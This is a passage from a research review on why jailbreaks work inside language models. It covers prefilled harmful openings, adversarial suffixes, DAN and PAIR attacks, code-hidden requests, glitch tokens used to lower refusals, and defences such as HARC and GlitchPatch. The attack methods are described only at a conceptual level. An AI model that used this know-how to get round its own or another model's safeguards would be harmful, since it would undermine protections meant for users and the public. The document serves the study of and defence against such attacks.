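They compared Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with their base models, which had no chat or safety training. They gave both versions 330 harmful requests, together with harmful answers they had already generated. At each token of the answer, they measured how much the two versions' next-token predictions differed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would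 have.

The reverse also holds. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the experimenters started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining rarely go on to help.

Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing very little. The probability of a harmful answer is a product,

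*p*(answer | request) = *p*(first token | request) × *p*(rest | request, first token)

and training can bring it close to zero by shrinking the first factor alone. If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009. An attack that gets the model past the first token leaves it with the 0.9.

Standard training methods do little to teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. The example answers that people write don't start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model writes itself, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) formalizes this account. It proves, under its assumptions, that the training signal stays concentrated on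 the early tokens from one update to the next, while predictions for later tokens remain close to the base model's.

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 examples. In each example, the model refuses either right after the request or after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this training. In the first four rows, the attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer. The two GCG rows use different sets of requests.

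| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, first set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |

After the training, attacks that supply an opening almost never worked, but suffixes still worked almost a fifth of the time. If suffixes worked only by getting the model to start agreeing, one would expect them to fail about as often. The knockout experiments suggest a plausible reason they don't. When an attacker supplies the opening, the template tokens still hold an undisturbed summary of the request, which a model trained to recover can use. A suffix both produces the opening and disturbs that summary.

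More recent models have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens. Newer training methods affect more of the reply. The staged training order in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppresses harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method does. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment and commit to a decision before it replies, which moves most of the effect of safety training from the opening words to the assessment. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still calls genuinely deep alignment an open challenge.

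### A verdict formed without the request

With a strong suffix, the token positions that determine whether the model refuses hold little information about the request. The model can still attend directly to the request while generating its reply, so it can answer even though those positions lack much of the information it would normally use to refuse.

The attack is a bypass if the template tokens end up with no assessment of the request, and corruption if they end up with a false one. A missing assessment would be enough for the attack to succeed, because chat models answer most requests and need some sign of a problem to refuse.

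The fading of the request in the early layers favours bypass, and so does the link between a suffix's dominance and the number of requests it works on. If the model reaches the same decision whatever the user asked, it is hardly judging the request. The results on attention sinks point at least partly towards corruption, because the suffix also adds changes of its own that count against refusing, which it would not need to do if it only crowded out the request. In Yu and colleagues' plot, attacked requests moved towards the region of harmless ones, which also looks like corruption at first sight.

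But a shift in activations towards the harmless region may not show whether the model judged the request harmless or never assessed it. If a model represents a harmless request only by the lack of a harmfulness signal, a template token that carries no information about the request will resemble one that carries information about a cake recipe request. A better test would keep the suffix and replace the harmful request with a harmless one. If the activations at the template tokens hardly changed, the model would not have been assessing the request there.

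*Any-Depth Alignment* comes closest to such a reading. It compared harmful and harmless conversations, including many jailbreak attempts, at the template tokens. The two groups overlapped heavily right after the prompt and separated only as the reply went on. This looks more as if the model had not yet assessed the prompt than as if it had assessed it wrongly. However, the overlap appears in a two-dimensional projection of the activations, which can hide differences, and the prompts were mostly readable jailbreaks, with no gibberish suffix.

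The same experiments show that the model can still judge harm. Inserting the template tokens again partway through a harmful reply raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. Against attacks through the prompt, including GCG, using a probe on the reinserted tokens to stop harmful replies reduced average attack success from over 50% to under 3%. The suffix was still in the text and the model's weights had not changed, but the new template tokens came after part of a harmful answer, which provided clear evidence of harm that was missing at the original tokens. The model may have recognized the danger in the reply and not in the request, so these results don't prove that it could have judged the request correctly to begin with.

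Bypass is the better description of the suffixes that dominate most strongly, because the request contributes so little to the template tokens just before the answer. It fits less well for suffixes that succeed with only moderate dominance. In those cases the template tokens still receive a fair amount of information from the request, so the suffix must either change how the model interprets the request or block the refusal that would otherwise follow.

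## Signs of recognised harm that remain when an attack succeeds

A model can comply with a harmful request while its activations still represent the request as harmful, which would suggest that the attack bypassed the model's deliberation. If the signs of recognised harm have also faded, the attack has either falsified the model's assessment or prevented the model from making one. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out, in a discussion of encoded prompts, that refusal rates can't distinguish these cases. A model that recognises harm but doesn't act on it needs a stronger link between recognition and refusal, while a model that misses the harm needs more or better safety data.

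### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the user's instruction are missing. This suggested that refusal often forms at those tokens, after the model has processed the whole request. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last template token.

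The most informative cases were harmful requests that the models had answered and harmless ones they had refused. The answered harmful requests lay close to other harmful requests at the last instruction token, but close to answered harmless requests at the last template token. The models seem to have represented these requests as harmful at the last instruction token and still complied.

Those were requests without jailbreaks. When Zhao and colleagues added jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some jailbreaks. They used the harm signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion attacks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

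Other studies of readable attacks found similar results. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues found that the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks, according to Kumar and Ahuja's *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026). *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that when an attack unfolds over several messages, harmful and harmless conversations stay easier to tell apart along harm directions than along refusal directions.

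An adversarial suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the model's activations at the request's tokens. A harm signal counts as having survived the attack only if it appears at the last token of the user's message, which is part of the suffix, or at the template tokens that follow.

### Attention heads that attacks suppress

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for surviving signals in the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They computed the refusal direction in a middle layer and traced it back through the earlier attention layers to estimate how much each head contributes to it at the end of the prompt. They then compared harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful attacks built on those same harmful requests.

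In Llama-3, 118 of the 416 attention heads analysed clearly separated harmful from harmless requests, as did 82 of the 480 in Llama-2. The table sorts these heads by what happened to their contribution when an attack succeeded.

| Contribution to the refusal direction under attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes little | 80 heads | 43 heads |
| Falls | 21 heads | 20 heads |
| Rises | 17 heads | 19 heads |

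More than 60% of the heads whose contribution fell were in the first four layers, and most of those whose contribution rose were in the middle layers. Yin and colleagues concluded that attacks suppress a few early heads and leave much of the model's safety signal in place.

To test the early heads, Yin and colleagues imitated the attack by subtracting the refusal direction from the output of some of these heads while the model processed a plain harmful request. Doing this to eight heads raised the rate of harmful answers from about zero to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Doing it to about 20 randomly chosen heads raised the rate to only 4.0% and 10.2%. A small disturbance early in the network is therefore enough to prevent refusal, although Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may also work in other ways.

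The opposite test was less conclusive. During successful attacks, suppressing the heads whose contribution had risen lowered average activation across the middle-layer heads by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3, so most of the surviving activation must come from elsewhere. Even before this suppression, the attacks had reduced the activation to about 56% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. The average also ignores signs, so a push away from refusal counts as much as a push towards it.

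It is also doubtful that the rising heads respond to the harm in the request. Yin and colleagues split each head's contribution by the token it came from. The request's own tokens affected the rising and falling heads about equally. The difference came from the tokens the attack added, which lowered the early heads' contributions by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the middle heads' by about as much. The middle heads may have detected that the prompt looked like an attack, which is useful for a defence but isn't the same as recognising what the user asked for. The heads that hardly changed are better evidence that recognition of the harm survived.

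Of the four attacks that Yin and colleagues name, only GCG uses a suffix. AutoDAN searches for readable prompts, many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request. Out of about 10,000 attempts, only 176 against Llama-3 and 378 against Llama-2 turned a refusal into a harmful answer. The main results pool the four methods, so a pattern that held for the readable attacks but not for suffixes could easily go unnoticed.

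### Can a detector use what survives?

Yin and colleagues also built a detector that averages the strongest harm-related activations and flags a prompt when the average exceeds a threshold. They tested it on attacks from GCG, AutoDAN and other methods, mixed with an equal number of harmless prompts. The table compares its macro-F1 score with that of a baseline that counts a refusal by the model as a detection. Macro-F1 balances missed attacks against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

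| Model | Refusal as the detector | Surviving activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.565 | 0.901 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.737 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.864 | 0.891 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.832 | 0.797 |

In three of these four models, the activations contained information about harm that the model's behaviour didn't show. However, the Llama-3 detector correctly passed only 41.8% of harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous. It must be partly detecting alarming wording, the same weakness that Wang and colleagues found in probes for harmfulness.

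A genuine harm signal may have no influence on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of matched requests. The experiment copied increasingly large parts of the model's representation of moral content from one request in a pair to the other. As the copied part grew, the model's moral judgements kept shifting further, but the effect on its refusals soon levelled off at about that of copying a single harm direction. Erasing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and left moral judgement almost unchanged.

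In OLMo-3, then, refusal depends on a narrow harm signal, and the model's wider moral knowledge has little influence. An attack that falsified this signal would corrupt deliberation even if a probe elsewhere in the network still detected harm. This may not be true of every model, since refusal in Llama-3.1-8B seemed to depend on broader moral content.

### Attacks that lower the harm signal itself

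In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured harm and refusal separately during attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They used Zhao and colleagues' two token positions and first checked how similar the harm and refusal directions are at each layer. In Llama, the directions are most similar around layer 12 of 32 and least similar between layers 20 and 28. An attack can most easily change one signal without the other in those late layers.

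The table shows what they found at layer 27 of Llama for successful examples of three readable attacks. Qwen showed a similar pattern.

| Attack | Method | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model an unrestricted persona | High | Low |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request | Low | High |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in a programming task | Low | Low |

DAN is a clear case of bypass because the model recognises the harm and complies anyway. CodeAttack prompts looked much like harmless ones on both measures, so the model apparently did not recognise the harm.

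PAIR is harder to explain, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was high. The harm signal probably has some influence of its own, since Zhao and colleagues found that adding the harm direction also makes models refuse harmless requests. A low harm signal may therefore have outweighed the high refusal signal.

Chua and colleagues repeated the measurements over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Both signals returned to about the level of other harmful text for DAN and PAIR, and more weakly for CodeAttack. With PAIR, the model failed to detect the harm in the request but detected it in its own answer. By then it had usually begun to comply, which fits the finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens.

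They left GCG out because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it. But that analysis concerned the refusal direction. Ball and colleagues also studied this direction and found that the most successful suffixes suppress it most strongly. DAN and CodeAttack both have a low refusal signal, so we can't use it to tell which of them a suffix resembles.

### Training harm and refusal to rise together

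If some attacks work by separating recognition from refusal, joining the two should make a model harder to attack. HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is Chua and colleagues' attempt to do this. For each harmful request in the training data, the method adds the penalty

max(0, *m* − *h*) + max(0, *m* − *r*)

where *h* is the cosine similarity between the activation and the harm direction, *r* is the same for the refusal direction, and *m* is a target value. Suppose the target is 0.5 and a request gives *h* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1. The harm signal is already high enough and adds nothing, while the refusal signal adds a penalty of 0.4, so training pushes it up. For harmless requests, the penalty applies to any positive value of either signal. Chua and colleagues apply the same penalties to the opening of the reply, and they also train the model to write refusals and to keep its ordinary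 answers close to the original ones.

The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data. Its first four rows show attack success rates, and the last shows how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests in a standard test. PAP disguises requests with persuasion, and DeepInception places them inside nested stories.

| Test | Llama: original | Llama: refusal training | Llama: HARC | Qwen: original | Qwen: refusal training | Qwen: HARC |
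|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| PAP | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| DeepInception | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| Wrong refusals | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

CodeAttack was the hardest attack for HARC to stop, as expected if the model has almost no harm signal for HARC to use. In Llama-3.1-70B, though, HARC cut the attack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%, perhaps because the larger model detects more of the harm hidden in the code.

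The table is better evidence that HARC is useful than that its explanation of jailbreaks is right. Ordinary refusal training did about as well against PAIR, and HARC's most consistent advantage was that it made the models refuse fewer harmless requests. The penalty also raises each signal separately, without directly making one depend on the other. The four attacks don't include DAN, which separates recognition from refusal most clearly and so would have been the best test of that explanation.

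### What GCG suffixes change before the reply begins

Scherbakov and colleagues studied suffixes using the 1,036 concept directions they had computed from pairs of stories. They ran a faster version of GCG on 620 harmful requests for each of three models. The table gives success rates on the larger set of 520 requests and some of the largest movements just before the reply.

| Model | Attack success | The suffix moved activations towards |
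|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9% | complying with hypothetical framings, fulfilling harmful requests in cipher, assisting with bioweapons |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.1% | gaming a preference model, pursuing a proxy objective, ignoring people outside the conversation |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 9.8% | disclosing secrets in role-play, treating all guidelines as equally flexible, pragmatic compromise |

The largest movements occurred about 70 to 80% of the way through each network. They show that the suffix had changed the model's state in ways related to safety before the model wrote anything. But nearly all of these labels describe how a model behaves, so they don't show whether the model still recognises the request as dangerous.

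The names of the individual directions are only approximate. Many of the directions nearly coincide. In Qwen, for example, the directions for warmth and empathy have a cosine similarity of 0.94, and four underlying directions account for half of the variation among all 1,036. A list of ten concepts may therefore describe one or two broad movements away from caution. Llama's ten largest movements also included one from inclusive to exclusive design, which has no obvious connection with jailbreaks.

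There is better evidence that the labels are meaningful in general. The directions picked out matching examples in real conversations, and replacing the most distinctive words in the stories barely changed the direction for eight of the ten concepts that Scherbakov and colleagues checked.

The movements are also not enough to make an attack work. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged the movements over all requests, including those where the suffix failed. Gemma's largest movement was about the same as Llama's (0.153 and 0.152 in cosine similarity), although the attack succeeded only about a quarter as often on Gemma. Such comparisons between models are rough, but Gemma evidently kept refusing most requests despite a similar shift.

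Their steering experiment gives better evidence of whether recognition survives. The steering that made Qwen's and Llama's answers to attacked requests less harmful caused safety refusals on 100 ordinary requests at most 0.6% of the time in Qwen and never in Llama. If the models represented attacked and harmless requests identically, the steering should have affected both in the same way, so some difference between them must have survived the attack.

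That difference could come from recognised harm, which would support bypass, or from the suffix itself, because the ordinary requests didn't have one. Steering the model on harmless requests that have suffixes would separate these possibilities. Gemma's results add little, since its average harmfulness score was already low and steering only reduced it from 0.101 to 0.091.

### The smallest change that restores refusal

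Kumar and Ahuja doubt that one explanation fits all jailbreaks. For each successful attack, their method, LOCA, searches for the smallest set of internal changes that makes the model refuse again.

LOCA uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which people can label by looking at the text that activates them. It runs the model on the original request, which the model refuses, and on the jailbreak. It then estimates how much closer the jailbreak's first-word probabilities would come to those of the refusal if one feature at one token took its value from the original run. The estimate is

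change in mismatch ≈ slope × (original value − jailbreak value)

where the slope is the rate at which the mismatch changes with that feature. If raising a feature by one unit lowers the mismatch by 0.5, and the feature is 1.5 units lower in the jailbreak, restoring it should lower the mismatch by about 0.75. LOCA makes the most helpful change, recalculates and repeats.

In Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight changes in an early layer were enough on average. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine, in layers from the 36th onwards. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. In Llama's early layers, the effective changes were mostly at the user's message tokens, while in middle layers they were more often at the template tokens. This fits the idea that the model first detects signs of harm in the message and later determines whether to refuse.

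Kumar and Ahuja describe an AutoDAN attack that told Llama to act in a "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 restored refusal. One raised a feature that normally responds to harmful requests, at a template token. The other lowered a feature that normally responds to harmless requests for computer code, at a punctuation mark in the prompt. They concluded that the attack had suppressed a concept linked to harmful prompts and made the request resemble a harmless programming question.

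This looks like corruption, especially the second change, which concerns how the model interpreted the prompt. The first is more ambiguous because a feature that responds at the template token after harmful requests could represent either the harm or the refusal that usually follows. Kumar and Ahuja call it a refusal concept.

Labels were less reliable in earlier layers. At layer 3, the last of five changes restored refusal by strengthening a feature associated with harmless questions, although one would expect this to make refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted the feature. LOCA also measures refusal mainly by the first word of the reply, which works poorly when the refusal and the harmful answer begin with the same word, such as "I". This happened in about 10% of the Llama cases they checked.

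### Which attacks fit bypass and which fit corruption

DAN fits bypass in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, because the harm signal stays high while the refusal signal falls. The persuasion attacks on Qwen2 mostly fit bypass too, since a detector based on the model's own harm signal catches three quarters of them. PAIR fits corruption better, because rewriting the request lowers the harm signal. CodeAttack also fits corruption better, although its low readings could instead mean that the model never assessed the hidden request. The AutoDAN case in Llama-3.1-8B looks like corruption, but it is a single example.

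The kind of attack seems to matter more than the model. PAIR and CodeAttack rewrite the request, so the model unsurprisingly interprets it differently. DAN leaves the request intact and adds reasons to answer it.

A GCG suffix also leaves the request intact, so bypass is the more likely explanation. The selective effect of steering in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B supports this, but the evidence is indirect because none of these experiments measured the harm direction after a successful suffix.

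Qwen moves towards fulfilling requests in cipher, which suggests that a suffix may corrupt the model's understanding of the prompt. This is the main reason to hesitate before concluding that suffixes bypass deliberation.

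## Glitch tokens and how models read text that looks meaningless

The clearest cases of a language model misreading its input involve glitch tokens. These are vocabulary items that hardly appeared in the model's training data, so the model handles them erratically, for example by outputting a different word when asked to repeat one. If adversarial suffixes worked the same way, they would corrupt deliberation by making the model misread its input.

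### How glitch tokens came to light

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding glitch tokens while building a program that, like GCG, searches for prompts. A model represents each token entering its first layer as a list of numbers called an embedding. They sorted the embeddings of GPT models into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same few odd strings kept turning up, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan", instead of typical members of the clusters. Many of these strings had embeddings close to the average of all 50,257.

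When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182". A GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions evaded the question, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user.

They then ran the whole vocabulary through that GPT-3 model and asked ChatGPT to repeat the few thousand suspicious tokens. It got 374 wrong. In one group of 241, the tokens were often pieces of familiar words, which ChatGPT completed (it returned "bsite" as "website", for example), while the other 133 had stranger effects.

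### Why some tokens go almost untrained

Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with very short units and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs that are frequent in a sample of text. A username that appears often enough in the sample becomes its own token. If developers then train the model on different text in which that username is rare, the model learns almost nothing about the token. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected this cause because many of the glitch tokens they found looked like Reddit usernames or scraps of code from online shops.

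*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) provides much better evidence for it. Land and Bartolo searched for under-trained tokens in many open models, some of which share a tokenizer.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training text | 10 of 993 candidates |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX's, with the same training text | 14 of 993 |
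| OLMo 7B | GPT-NeoX's, with different training text | 178 of 993 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's, with different training text | 200 of 999 |

Models that reuse a tokenizer built from other text have more bad tokens. A single document can produce them. In the coding model StarCoder2, several tokens for Swiss German dialects came from one file of solutions to a word game.

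Land and Bartolo could find these tokens without searching the training text because a lack of training affects a token's embedding. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. If a token occurs in the text, its embedding also receives updates that counteract the shrinkage, while the embedding of an unused token just gets shorter. If each step shortened it by 0.01%, less than a ten-thousandth of its original length would remain after 100,000 steps.

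Some models use the same embeddings for reading and writing, so this test doesn't work on them. Training pushes all tokens that are never the right next word in a similar direction, so Land and Bartolo instead measured

distance = 1 − (*e* · *u*) / (|*e*| |*u*|)

where *e* is the token's embedding and *u* is the average embedding of tokens known to be unused. The distance is 0 when the two point the same way, which suggests that the token is unused too.

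They tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. A candidate counted as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. Between 0.1% and 1% of a typical vocabulary met this strict standard. For OLMo, whose training data are public, the embedding measures closely tracked how often each token appeared in that data.

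### What happens inside the model

A broader survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested whether seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2, could repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch token if a model failed any of the three tests. The survey found 7,895 glitch tokens, about 4% of the 182,517 tokens in three tokenizers. Misspellings and random characters were the most common symptoms.

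The fault can depend on one space. In one of their examples, OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 gave a sensible answer to a question about the game studio Nitrome. When the experimenters deleted a space, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model started talking about curry dishes.

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared the internal effects of glitch tokens and normal tokens. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the MLP activations for normal tokens formed a compact cluster, while those for glitch tokens were widely scattered. Attention weights also differed in an example from Qwen-7B-Chat, where they were mostly below 0.2 for normal tokens but concentrated between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. The differences in Llama-2 were largest in layers 19 to 31, close to the output, so the disturbance seems to start small and grow as it passes through the network.

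They then tried to repair the model's behaviour by correcting these activations. They identified neurons, the individual units of an MLP, that were active for more than 99% of normal tokens, and others that were inactive for all normal tokens. When the model processed a glitch token, they added *β* to the activation of each neuron that should have been active and divided the activation of each neuron that should have been inactive by *α*. With *β* = 1.5 and *α* = 4, an activation of 0.2 in the first group would rise to 1.7, and an activation of 2 in the second would fall to 0.5.

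This repaired an average of 50.06% of glitch tokens across five models, from 37.6% in Mistral-7B to 62.6% in Llama-2. It also lowered Llama-2's score on a general knowledge test from 45.3% to 41.7%.

The correction only makes activations more like those of normal tokens in general, so it adds no information about which token is in the input. If the model then repeats the token correctly, the activations must already have contained that information. In about half of the cases, then, the model could still identify the token, and it failed because of the abnormal processing that followed.

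### Repairing a token by splitting it

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and alters only how its input is split into tokens. In one example, the string "fortawesome" is a single glitch token, and the model wrongly describes it as a fort-building game. When the model receives the same letters as several well-learned tokens, it correctly describes a library of icons.

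Choosing a good split is difficult. An obvious method is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token, which leaves the two smaller tokens it came from. This fixed 37% of glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it broke 10% and 6% of the normal tokens. For example, "Infrastructure" is a normal token in Qwen, but the tokenizer builds it from the glitch token "rastructure" and can't build it once the merge rule for "rastructure" is deleted.

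For each glitch token, GlitchPatch lists the ways to split the same string into normal tokens, estimates which will work best, and tests up to eight of them on repeating, spelling and counting. It stores the best split in a lookup table if that split passes further tests. When a user's text contains the glitch token, GlitchPatch substitutes the stored split and leaves every other token unchanged.

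Across ten models, this method repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens without making any normal token fail. GlitchProber repaired 24.63% on the same models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the repair rate rose from 85.4% for tokens with one to three alternative splits to 98.7% for those with more than 50. The method could not repair the 5% with no alternative split.

Tang and colleagues use the same broad definition as the survey, under which 12 to 20% of each vocabulary is glitchy. Between 15% and 29% of those tokens fail only the character-counting test, so they aren't all as badly learned as "SolidGoldMagikarp". But the method works almost as well under a narrower definition, repairing 82.2% of the tokens that the models could not repeat.

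The team also inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each model they tested. The models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of these requests, and the repair reduced this to 6.1%. The text contained the same characters before and after the repair, so the difference must come from how the model processed them. Badly learned tokens can evidently make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, as well as cause spelling errors.

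It is unclear whether reasoning models handle glitch tokens better. Tang and colleagues tested several recent models, but they switched off written reasoning in the Qwen models and limited replies in the glitch tests to 64 tokens. A chain of thought might help if the model spelled out the string and then worked from the spelling, but it could also start from the misreading and build on it. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitches in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so newer models still have the problem, but these reports don't show how common it is or whether longer reasoning helps.

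### Where the fault lies

GlitchPatch changes only which embeddings enter the first layer, so its success shows that the fault in most glitch tokens lies at the input. The model can process the string when it is split into familiar tokens, but it never learned to process the single token that normally replaces them. GlitchProber's partial success is compatible with this, because the method corrects some of the disturbance that the bad token causes later in the model.

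An adversarial suffix consists mostly of well-learned tokens in an order chosen by a search. The search could happen to pick a glitch token, but it doesn't need one. The repairs that work against suffixes also act at a later point, without changing how the model reads the individual tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues restored refusal by stopping the template tokens from attending to the suffix, and Yu and colleagues restored it by resetting activations along the refusal direction. The fault lies in how the whole string influences the positions after it.

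Splitting a suffix's tokens differently might stop it from working too. That wouldn't show that the tokens were badly learned, because the search tuned the string token by token and many other small changes could also break it.

The two phenomena also differ in how they affect the model's predictions. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, look for glitch tokens with a gradient search related to GCG, but their search maximises the model's uncertainty about the next token. They measure this with entropy,

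*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and *p* is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain, and it is 2 bits if the model considers four tokens equally likely. On average across ten models, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner picked were real glitch tokens, about 10% more than the best earlier method found. High uncertainty is therefore a useful sign of a glitch token, although ChatGPT's consistent answer of "distribute" shows that a model can also be reliably wrong. GCG searches for nearly the opposite effect, since it tries to make one particular opening as likely as possible.

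### Can gibberish carry meaning?

Well-learned tokens in a strange order may still mean something to a model. A suffix could then mislead the model the way a false statement misleads a reader, which would be a different kind of corruption from misreading a token.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found that unintelligible strings can replace many ordinary prompts and produce similar behaviour, even in models other than the one used to find them. Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined what each token in such strings contributes. They had six models continue passages from Wikipedia, then used a version of GCG to find ten-token strings that produced exactly the same continuations. Their main analysis covers 208 strings for Pythia-6.9B.

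They first deleted as many tokens as they could without changing the continuation. This shortened 73.2% of the strings and removed about a fifth of all tokens. The search has to produce ten tokens even when fewer would work, so some are probably filler. They could almost never remove the last token, which usually led naturally into the continuation. One string contained pieces about autoimmunity and antibodies and ended in "they", and the model continued that they attack the body's own tissues.

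The team then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in turn. Some tokens were fillers, which the team could replace with many unrelated tokens but couldn't delete. Others acted as keywords and allowed only a few substitutes, often with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Changing a keyword sometimes changed the continuation in a sensible way. When the team replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada instead of the largest in Arizona.

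The order of the tokens in these strings also matters. Shuffling all the tokens reduced the overlap with the original continuation to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and shuffling all but the last token reduced it to 0.06. Ordinary prompts behaved similarly. On average, the experimenters could delete 61% of their tokens without changing the continuation, but shuffling the remaining tokens ruined it. The model seems to process both kinds of text in much the same way, relying heavily on a few words and on local order.

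This partly explains why gibberish prompts work, but not all of it applies to suffixes. In a chat model, template tokens separate the suffix from the reply, so the suffix's last token can't lead directly into the answer. The strings were also meant to make models reproduce harmless text, and most of those models had no safety training to overcome.

### Gibberish made to preserve a message

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested more directly whether text that looks meaningless carries meaning for a model. They shuffled the words of a sentence and inserted special characters. They then used a GCG-like search to change the tokens, aiming to maximize the probability that two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, would translate the string back into the original sentence.

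The experimenters next gave models the gibberish as background and asked questions about it in plain English. One test used facts about invented people and things, which the models could not have known already. The other used 100 simple arithmetic problems. The table shows the average share of correct answers. The shuffled text, where the search starts, has the original words in random order among special characters.

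| Test and models | Plain text | Shuffled text | Optimised gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, the two search models | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts, five other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic, the two search models | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Arithmetic, five other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The comparison with shuffled text is the most informative. The optimised strings did much better than the shuffled ones, even in models not used in the search, including GPT-4o. If the models only picked out familiar words, the optimised strings should have had no advantage. The search must have restored some information about how the words fit together, perhaps partly by moving related words closer to each other.

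Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned three base models on 1,000 instructions translated into gibberish and paired with normal answers. In a standard comparison of answer quality, these models won 47 to 52% of the time against versions trained on the plain instructions. Training on random tokens instead gave clearly worse results, so the gibberish had preserved some useful information about each task.

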